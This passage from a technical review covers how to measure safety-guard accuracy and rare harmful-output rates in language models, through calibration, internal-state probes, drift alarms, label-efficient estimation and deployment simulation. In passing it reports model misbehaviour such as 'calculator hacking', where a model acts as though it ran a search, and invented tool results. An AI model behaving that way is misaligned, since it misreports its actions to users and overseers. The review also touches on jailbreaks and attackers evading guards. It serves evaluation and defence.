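
AC would therefore put WildGuard's accuracy on these prompts at least 8 points too low. DoC would probably do worse. If WildGuard was overconfident by 14.4 points on the source data, DoC would subtract that gap from a confidence that was already too low, putting its estimate at least 22 points below the true accuracy. From these estimates, a developer would think the guard's accuracy had dropped sharply on jailbreaks, although it still caught most of them.

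DoC can also err in the other direction when the chat model changes. Liu and colleagues split one set of responses to jailbreaks by the model that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 points on Qwen's responses to 37.3 on Koala's. Some of this variation is chance, since the subsets come from dividing one dataset ten ways. But if Llama Guard's calibration error was all overconfidence, a developer who fitted DoC on Llama 2's responses and then switched to Solar would overestimate the guard's accuracy by about 39 points. Developers who change the chat model therefore need new labelled responses, even if they keep the same guard.

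One reason for the variation may be that the prompt affects how a guard classifies the response. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 responses that consisted of a single space. The average probability it assigned to the blank response being safe was 62.9% when the prompt was safe and 16.4% when the prompt was harmful. Such a guard may flag a correct refusal because the request was harmful.

Recalibration helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each guard on one small set of prompts and applied it to the other datasets. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4 to 14.0 points, but MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5. They also tried batch calibration, which corrects the scores using their average over unlabelled target items, but it raised WildGuard's ECE on prompts to 21.3. They suspect that batch calibration fails when the mix of safe and unsafe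 items differs a lot between datasets, as it would in real traffic.

### Newer guards

Hu's 2026 comparison gives separate figures for the two errors:

| Guard | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6 |

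WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlap with one of the six benchmarks. Where Hu knew of no overlap, the guards had an average ECE of 13 points, compared with 20.5 for six general-purpose chat models doing the same job.

A model can have a low ECE and still miss much of the harm. Among the five chat models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7 points, and the highest miss rate, at 54%. Its ECE was 31.0 points on harmful items and 6.3 on harmless ones. If only 1% of the traffic were harmful, its overall ECE could not exceed about 6.5 points. It would look well calibrated because almost all the traffic would be harmless.

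Temperature scaling worked much better for Hu than for Liu and colleagues, cutting the chat models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so there was no shift between them. The two studies also used different models, but the difference in results is consistent with findings on image classifiers, where a temperature fitted on source data often stopped working after a shift.

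Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried to improve calibration by changing what the guard predicts. Their LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the score $s$, which gives the probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ that the text is unsafe:

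$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}), \qquad p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

LLaDA-Guard is meant to base its verdict on the whole text. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdicts of ordinary guards, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. Across held-out safety benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an expected calibration error of 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard.

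The conversion from $s$ to a probability assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. By Bayes' rule, a developer who knew the true share $h$ of unsafe texts could correct for this by adding $\log\frac{h}{1-h}$ to the score. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 if half of texts are unsafe, but only 0.07 if 1% are. This correction would handle changes in the traffic mix if the score were an exact log-likelihood ratio, but LLaDA-Guard only approximates one, and the developer would still have to estimate $h$.

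Guards that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to use with these methods. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made safety classifiers more accurate overall but pushed their scores towards 0 and 1. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless request for a short video script about earning money with AI tools was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Errors made with near-certainty are hard to separate from correct verdicts, and they make ATC's threshold fragile because it has to fall among almost identical scores.

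### A probe for each verdict

Sandoval and Topcu replace the guard's confidence with an estimate based on its internal state. Guards usually start as general language models, and fine-tuning them for safety may leave behind information that the verdict ignores. Regime-Conditional Verification (RCV) looks for that information in four steps:

1. Run the guard on labelled pairs of prompts and responses, and record its verdict and the values in its last layer (4,096 or 5,120 numbers, depending on the guard).
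2. Train one probe on the pairs it called safe and another on those it called unsafe. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts whether the verdict agrees with the developer's policy.
3. Calibrate each probe on further labelled pairs.
4. In use, send each new item to the probe for its verdict, and reverse the verdict if the probe puts the chance that it is right below one half.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver, with two public datasets of 16,422 and 11,708 pairs. GPT-5-Nano, an OpenAI model, supplied the reference labels by applying a written policy to every pair. Each run used about 80% of a dataset's pairs for training and calibration, so the method needs thousands of labels at the start.

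On held-out pairs from the same datasets, the probes had an ECE of 1.1 to 1.4 points. Separate probes for the two verdicts gave higher accuracy than a shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons. Nearly all of the gain came from the separate probes. Also calibrating each verdict separately changed average accuracy by less than 0.03 points, so the calibration problem in the mixture formula was small once each verdict had its own probe.

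The table shows accuracy against GPT-5-Nano's labels, and the share of the unsafe items missed by the guard that the probes caught. The last column is for probes that saw only the guard's confidence score:

| Guard and dataset | Accuracy, guard alone | Accuracy, with RCV | Missed items caught, internal state | Missed items caught, score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% | 92.6% | 70% | 22% |
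| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% | 93.2% | 38% | 6% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% | 92.0% | 81% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% | 94.3% | 35% | 10% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% | 94.5% | 29% | 3% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% | 93.3% | 55% | 45% |

The probes that used only the score caught fewer missed items in all twelve comparisons that Sandoval and Topcu ran, by 9 to 49 points. They explain that missed unsafe items get confident "safe" verdicts, so the score gives little sign of an error. This is a serious problem for AC, DoC and ATC, which use only the score. ATC overestimates accuracy in exactly this case, when wrong items are above the threshold. The score was much more useful for Beaver, which outputs a number for how harmful a response is, than for the two guards that write their verdict as a word.

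RCV can also adapt a guard to a new rule. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that counts agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the response contains nothing harmful. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver had not been trained on this rule, and on PKU-SafeRLHF they caught about 12 points less of this kind of violation than of the kinds covered by their training. The probes narrowed that gap to at most 1.8 points. This required labels under the new rule, but the guards did not need retraining.

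Part of the gain in the table may reflect how GPT-5-Nano tends to label more than what the policy says. Its labels agreed with the datasets' human labels on 92 to 93% of pairs, and most of the gains are smaller than the 7 to 8% disagreement. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same verdicts against the human labels, accuracy rose in four of the six cases. It fell slightly for Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, and from 98.7% to 95.7% for WildGuard on the same data. WildGuard's training data overlap with WildGuardMix, so its verdicts started unusually close to the human labels.

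### An alarm when the traffic changes

Averaging the probes' error estimates would give the rates of missed harm and over-blocking, but only while the probes stay calibrated. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that calibration can fail once the traffic drifts. For monitoring, they therefore count how many verdicts have an estimated correctness below 0.5 and how many below 0.95, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. An alarm goes off when a count stays above its usual rate. The alarm is a signal to collect new labels, not a measure of how far accuracy has fallen.

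To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes without ten categories of harm. In each run, they then added one of these categories to the traffic of Llama Guard 3, raising the category's share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten for each category, at a median share of 11.5%. At that point, about 7,300 items had passed through since the drift began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. All these alarms came from "safe" verdicts. In 20 further runs, they added harmless items that the guard wrongly blocked, and the alarm on "unsafe" verdicts went off every time.

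The monitor also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic, or 16%. Sandoval and Topcu had set the thresholds to allow up to 30%. The 90 runs replay one stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent samples. A service that handles a million responses a day would process 19,000 items in less than half an hour, so with unchanged thresholds the same rate would mean about eight false alarms a day.

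A simpler alternative to the probes ignores correctness and uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distribution of the guard's confidence scores has changed. It also detected all 100 drifts, at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alarms on the 90 clean runs. Changes in traffic can be detected from the confidence scores almost as early as with the probes, although the scores are poor at identifying which verdicts are wrong.

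ATC did much worse in this role. Sandoval and Topcu used it as a monitor by counting the items below its threshold, and it gave an alarm on all 90 clean runs. The share of items below the threshold was 6.1% in the data used to set the alarm and 7.3% in later traffic of the same kind. An error of about a point would be good in most tests of ATC as an accuracy estimator, but here the difference accumulated over thousands of items and set off the alarm. With a stricter limit on false alarms and a better way of setting the alarm level, its false alarm rate fell to 8 in 90.

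After an alarm, the developer labels 300 recent items, updates the probes and checks them on another 300. If the check fails, the developer can label up to 900 more items before giving up and retraining the guard. Of the 100 simulated episodes, 79 ended with probes that met the earlier standard to within 5 points. The median number of labels used was 600.

In five longer simulations of repeated drift, new categories arrived one after another, and each repaired category became part of the traffic that the monitor treated as normal. Two of these sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm (fraud, arriving fifth, and material harm, arriving fourth). Both categories had set off the alarm every time when Sandoval and Topcu added them to clean traffic. By the end of these two sequences, earlier attack material made up 54% of the normal mix in one and 43% in the other, so the new category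 did not move the counts. Without an alarm nobody collects labels, so the developer would not learn whether the guard was failing.

This drift is all simulated. Real changes in traffic may affect several categories at once or grow unevenly, and attackers may change their wording to get past the guard. Sandoval and Topcu also point out that both datasets are in English and contain only single exchanges, and that they tested the alarm on only one guard.

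### When the developer sees only the verdict

RCV needs access to the guard's internals, and AC, DoC and ATC need at least its probabilities, but some commercial guards return only a verdict. For these, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains or prompts a second model to predict whether the guard's verdict is right. The second model is given the text and the verdict, and learns from labelled data of other kinds. The paper also considers services that promise customers that no person will read their messages, where a model may still be able to check the traffic.

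They tested three guards on 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text, each time leaving out one dataset and learning from the other twelve. The guards did badly on this mix. Qwen3Guard 8B, for example, was right 68% of the time and missed 46% of the unsafe items. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, predicted correctness with the following accuracy:

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Best accuracy of GPT-5.4 in predicting correctness | Datasets where it beat trusting the guard |
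|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

With only two labels, calling a verdict wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 therefore acts as a second guard, and its accuracy in predicting whether the first guard is correct is its own accuracy as a classifier. The share of verdicts it accepts can serve as an estimate of the first guard's accuracy, but its own mistakes affect that estimate. It improved on Qwen3Guard's verdicts by 11 points on average, but did so on fewer than half of the datasets, so its benefit on a new kind of traffic is hard to predict.

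Smaller models that could run on all traffic gained less. The best fine-tuned one, Phi-4 14B, improved on trusting the guard by 7 to 15 points. For customers who do not let even a model read their messages, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each text with a noisy string of bits derived from it. A classifier using these strings gained at most 3 points, and for Qwen3Guard did slightly worse than trusting every verdict.

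Faulkner and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities could still rank verdicts usefully after their calibration had degraded on a new dataset. They warn that systematic errors in these probabilities would bias any estimate of overall performance. Ranking also had limits, since even the best methods had to set aside 48 to 62.5% of each guard's decisions to keep the error rate among the accepted verdicts down to 15%.

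## What can be estimated when harmful answers are rare?

A released chat model may give a harmful answer only once in every 10,000 answers. At a million answers a day, that is 100 harmful ones. If only harmful answers count as mistakes, its accuracy is 99.99%, and a model that fails ten times as often has an accuracy of 99.9%. ATC's accuracy estimate on new ImageNet images, among its best results, was off by 0.8 percentage points, which is 80 times the first model's failure rate of 0.01%.

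### Too few failures to fit a threshold

A source set of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average. It contains none 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

If a source set of 10,000 items contains one harmful answer, ATC places the threshold so that one source item is not above it, for example at the lowest score in the set. When the developer applies this threshold to new answers from the same distribution, on average 1 in 10,000 will score below it, but the 95% range runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,700 because a single item determines the threshold. If the source set contains no harmful answer, ATC has no failure to fit its threshold to. Fitting a separate threshold for answers doesn't help, since it would depend on the same one item or none. DoC is also unreliable here, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points in mean confidence changes its estimate by ten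 times the harm rate.

A developer who finds no failures can still give an upper limit. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 10,000 answers is harmful, the limit is 0.03%, three times the rate in the example. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled answers, none of them harmful. A model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass that test 5% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate would pass 74% of the time. If one answer is harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 labelled answers to show the same bound.

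Measuring the rate takes more labels than bounding it. To estimate it to within half its value with 95% confidence, reviewers have to find about 15 harmful answers. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, that means labelling about 154,000. At that rate, each of the 300-item audits that Sandoval and Topcu used to repair their probes would have a 3% chance of containing a harmful answer. All these figures assume that reviewers label a random sample of current traffic and make no mistakes.

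### Correcting a guard's count

A guard model can label every answer, but it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it flags 1.2% of answers. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers that it flags, is 0.90, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it flags, is 0.010. The share it flags, $\hat p$, mixes the two, and solving for the true rate of harm $\theta$ gives

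$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.012 - 0.010}{0.90 - 0.010} \approx 0.22\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If a shift in traffic raises the FPR from 0.010 to 0.012, the corrected rate is zero. If the FPR falls to 0.008, the corrected rate is 0.45%. A change of 0.2 percentage points in how often the guard flags harmless answers can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

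Chance error in the measured FPR causes a similar problem. If the developer measured the FPR on 1,000 harmless answers, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Chance error in the TPR matters far less. Measuring the TPR on only 100 harmful answers adds less than 0.01 points of uncertainty, because the formula multiplies the error in the TPR by the small rate of harm. Lee and colleagues therefore label a small pilot set first and use it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between harmful and harmless answers.

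If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful, this guard would flag 1.009% of all answers, and only 0.009 percentage points of that would be harmful answers. The rest would be false alarms. Using the guard to estimate the harm rate to within half its value would take about 19 million labelled harmless answers, over 100 times as many labels as counting harmful answers directly.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of harmful and harmless answers changes, as long as the guard's two error rates stay the same. But those rates depend on what the answers are like and which model wrote them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The difference between its true and false positive rates was 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. The formula divides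 by this difference, so a small value magnifies every other error. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident comparison that ranked them in the wrong order. The guard in the example has a difference of 0.89, so dividing by it adds little error. The problem there is subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

A corrected count can have a very wide margin of error when it includes the uncertainty in the judges' error rates. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the formula to audit how often 17 models agree with authoritarian statements, and redrew its human-labelled sample many times to account for this uncertainty. For EuroLLM 9B, the corrected rate was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

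### Adding a small labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference starts from labels and uses the guard to adjust them. Reviewers label a random sample of $n$ answers, and the guard labels the same sample and a much larger set of $N$ unlabelled answers. Write $Y$ for the reviewers' verdict and $f$ for the guard's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

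The first term is the rate in the labelled sample. The bracket measures how much lower the share of flagged answers happens to be in that sample than in the traffic as a whole, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to this difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the guard is biased.

Suppose reviewers find 20 harmful answers among 10,000, a rate of 0.20%. The guard flags 1.15% of those 10,000 answers and 1.2% of a million others. The estimate is 0.25% with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.21% with $\lambda = 0.17$.

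The smaller weight is better here. For the same guard error rates as before and a true rate of 0.22%, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points from the labels alone and 0.10 with $\lambda = 1$, because the guard's many false alarms add noise. A weight of 0.17 is close to the best possible and reduces the number of labels needed by about 15%.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule for this saving. When unlabelled data are plentiful and $\lambda$ has its best value, the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the guard's verdicts and the truth. For a guard with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.010, their formulas give the following numbers of labels for a 95% margin of half the rate:

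| Rate of harm | Share of flagged answers that are harmful | Labels saved | Labels needed alone | Labels needed with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 42% | 1,520 | 880 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% | 15,400 | 14,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 153,600 | 152,400 |

The guard would save 80% of the labels at a harm rate of 10%, but almost none at 1 in 10,000, where setting $\lambda = 1$ would make the standard error about ten times that from the labels alone. To save 43% at the lower rate, the guard's FPR would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the rate of harm.

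*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the corrected count, even with $\lambda = 1$, when reviewers draw the labelled sample from the same traffic. With old labels, the corrected count can be more accurate. Suppose harm rises from 0.22% to 1% while the guard's error rates stay the same, so it now flags 1.89% of answers. The corrected count gives 1%. Prediction-powered inference with last month's labels and a weight of 0.17 gives 0.34%, because most of its estimate still comes from last month's rate.

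Reviewers can also concentrate on the answers that the guard flags. In a million answers with 100 harmful ones, the guard would flag about 10,100, including 90 of the harmful ones. Labelling all of these shows that at least 90 answers in a million are harmful. The ten that the guard missed are among the other 990,000. If reviewers check 10,000 of those and find none harmful, there could still be up to about 300 more by the 3/n rule, so the rate lies between 90 and 390 per million. This takes about 20,000 labels, far fewer than a direct measurement, but the upper end depends mostly on the answers that the guard passed.

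Semi-supervised evaluation, which Shanmugam and colleagues tested with 20 to 100 labels, faces the same limit. Its algorithm estimates the probability of each label for each unlabelled item, refits the score distributions using those estimates, and repeats. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, a set of 1,000 unlabelled answers would usually contain no harmful one, and 100 labelled answers would contain one only 1% of the time. The algorithm would then fit a distribution for harmful answers without any examples. The mathematical guarantee that Shanmugam and colleagues give is for two equally common labels.

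### Replaying past conversations

Deployment simulation does not use confidence scores. A developer takes conversations that users had with the current model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent traffic, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
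2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known kinds.
4. Have a grader, itself a language model, check every reply for each kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. The study did not track over-refusal, although a grader could look for it in the same replies.

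Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and realised rates was 0.91. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so even a forecast that got only the rough size of each rate right would correlate well.

Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the set's six misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts showed no change.

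Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. The table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast by simulation | Rate for the previous model | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
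| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The rate in the first row is close to 1 in 10,000, and the forecast was almost exact. The largest error was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecasts for disallowed content were closer, but eight of the 11 were below the actual rate, so they made the model look safer than it was.

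Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its production data, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4 was released. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and both corrections made deployment simulation look worse.

The method uses the graders before and after release, so a grader's consistent mistakes affect both rates without reducing the agreement between them. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 10 per 100,000, nearly as high as the realised rate for help with non-violent crime. A developer who wants the true rate of harm still needs people to label some of the replies.

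Forecasting from past conversations also assumes that future ones will resemble them. This held fairly well between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, where using the new model's own conversations instead of the older model's changed the forecasts less than the environment did. But Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same after a large change in what a model can do. Past conversations also can't include prompts that users will devise to get around the new model. The rates don't cover business customers, programmers who use OpenAI's API, or conversations with attached files, because the sample left them out.

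Sample size limits how rare a failure the method can find. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, or 20/n, which is more conservative than the 3/n rule. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it.

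Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer can also try to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this using each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in a single response to that prompt. For a harmful request, this is roughly 1 minus the refusal probability, and it can be above zero even if the model refused every time during testing.

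Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\log(-\log p_n)$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, then extends the line to a larger $n$. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Then $-\log p_n$ is 9.2 at $n = 100$ and 6.9 at $n = 1{,}000$, so it shrinks by a quarter when $n$ grows tenfold. Continuing the pattern gives 5.2 for one prompt in 10,000 and 3.9 for one in 100,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. So even if the model refused all 1,000 test prompts, the method could forecast that one of the next 100,000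 would succeed about once in 50 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output over as many as 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. The method can therefore show that a failure is likely to appear, but it can't give a precise rate.

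Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to compute from the model's token probabilities but doesn't account for other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, but checking for a keyword is a crude way to grade replies.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and used a model trained as a judge to count harmful replies. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. After 10,000 sampled replies to each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one reply that the judge classified as harmful. Sampling this many replies takes a lot of compute. Their statistical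 method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's weights.

The 74% is the share of requests that fail at least once in 10,000 attempts, not the rate of harmful compliance, and most of those requests may fail very rarely. The figure also depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless refusal in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as failures even if the model never gave a harmful reply.

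Even a few replies per prompt can change the measured failure rate. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) counted a prompt as a failure if any of up to five replies was harmful. The failure rate rose with the number of replies, mostly between one and about three. Sampling one reply per prompt therefore understates how many prompts can produce a harmful reply. The estimated average rate of harmful compliance does not have this bias, provided the prompts are a random sample of traffic.

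Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when they don't. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that small differences matter. They had a model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass the target models' safety training. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability rose from less than one in a million to 19%. When Angell and colleagues split the reworded requests at random into a test set and a deployment set, the forecasts matched the deployment results well, but a random split gives both sets the same distribution.

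*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour under an explicit distribution of prompts. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates similar ones, and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each step and the share of the last group that shows the behaviour. If three steps each keep 10% and 30% of the last group show the behaviour, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. As few as 200 replies can be enough for an estimate. The paper applies the method to excessively long and repetitive replies, not to harmful ones, and the estimates varied substantially with the procedure that generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as reference measures for comparing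 models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.
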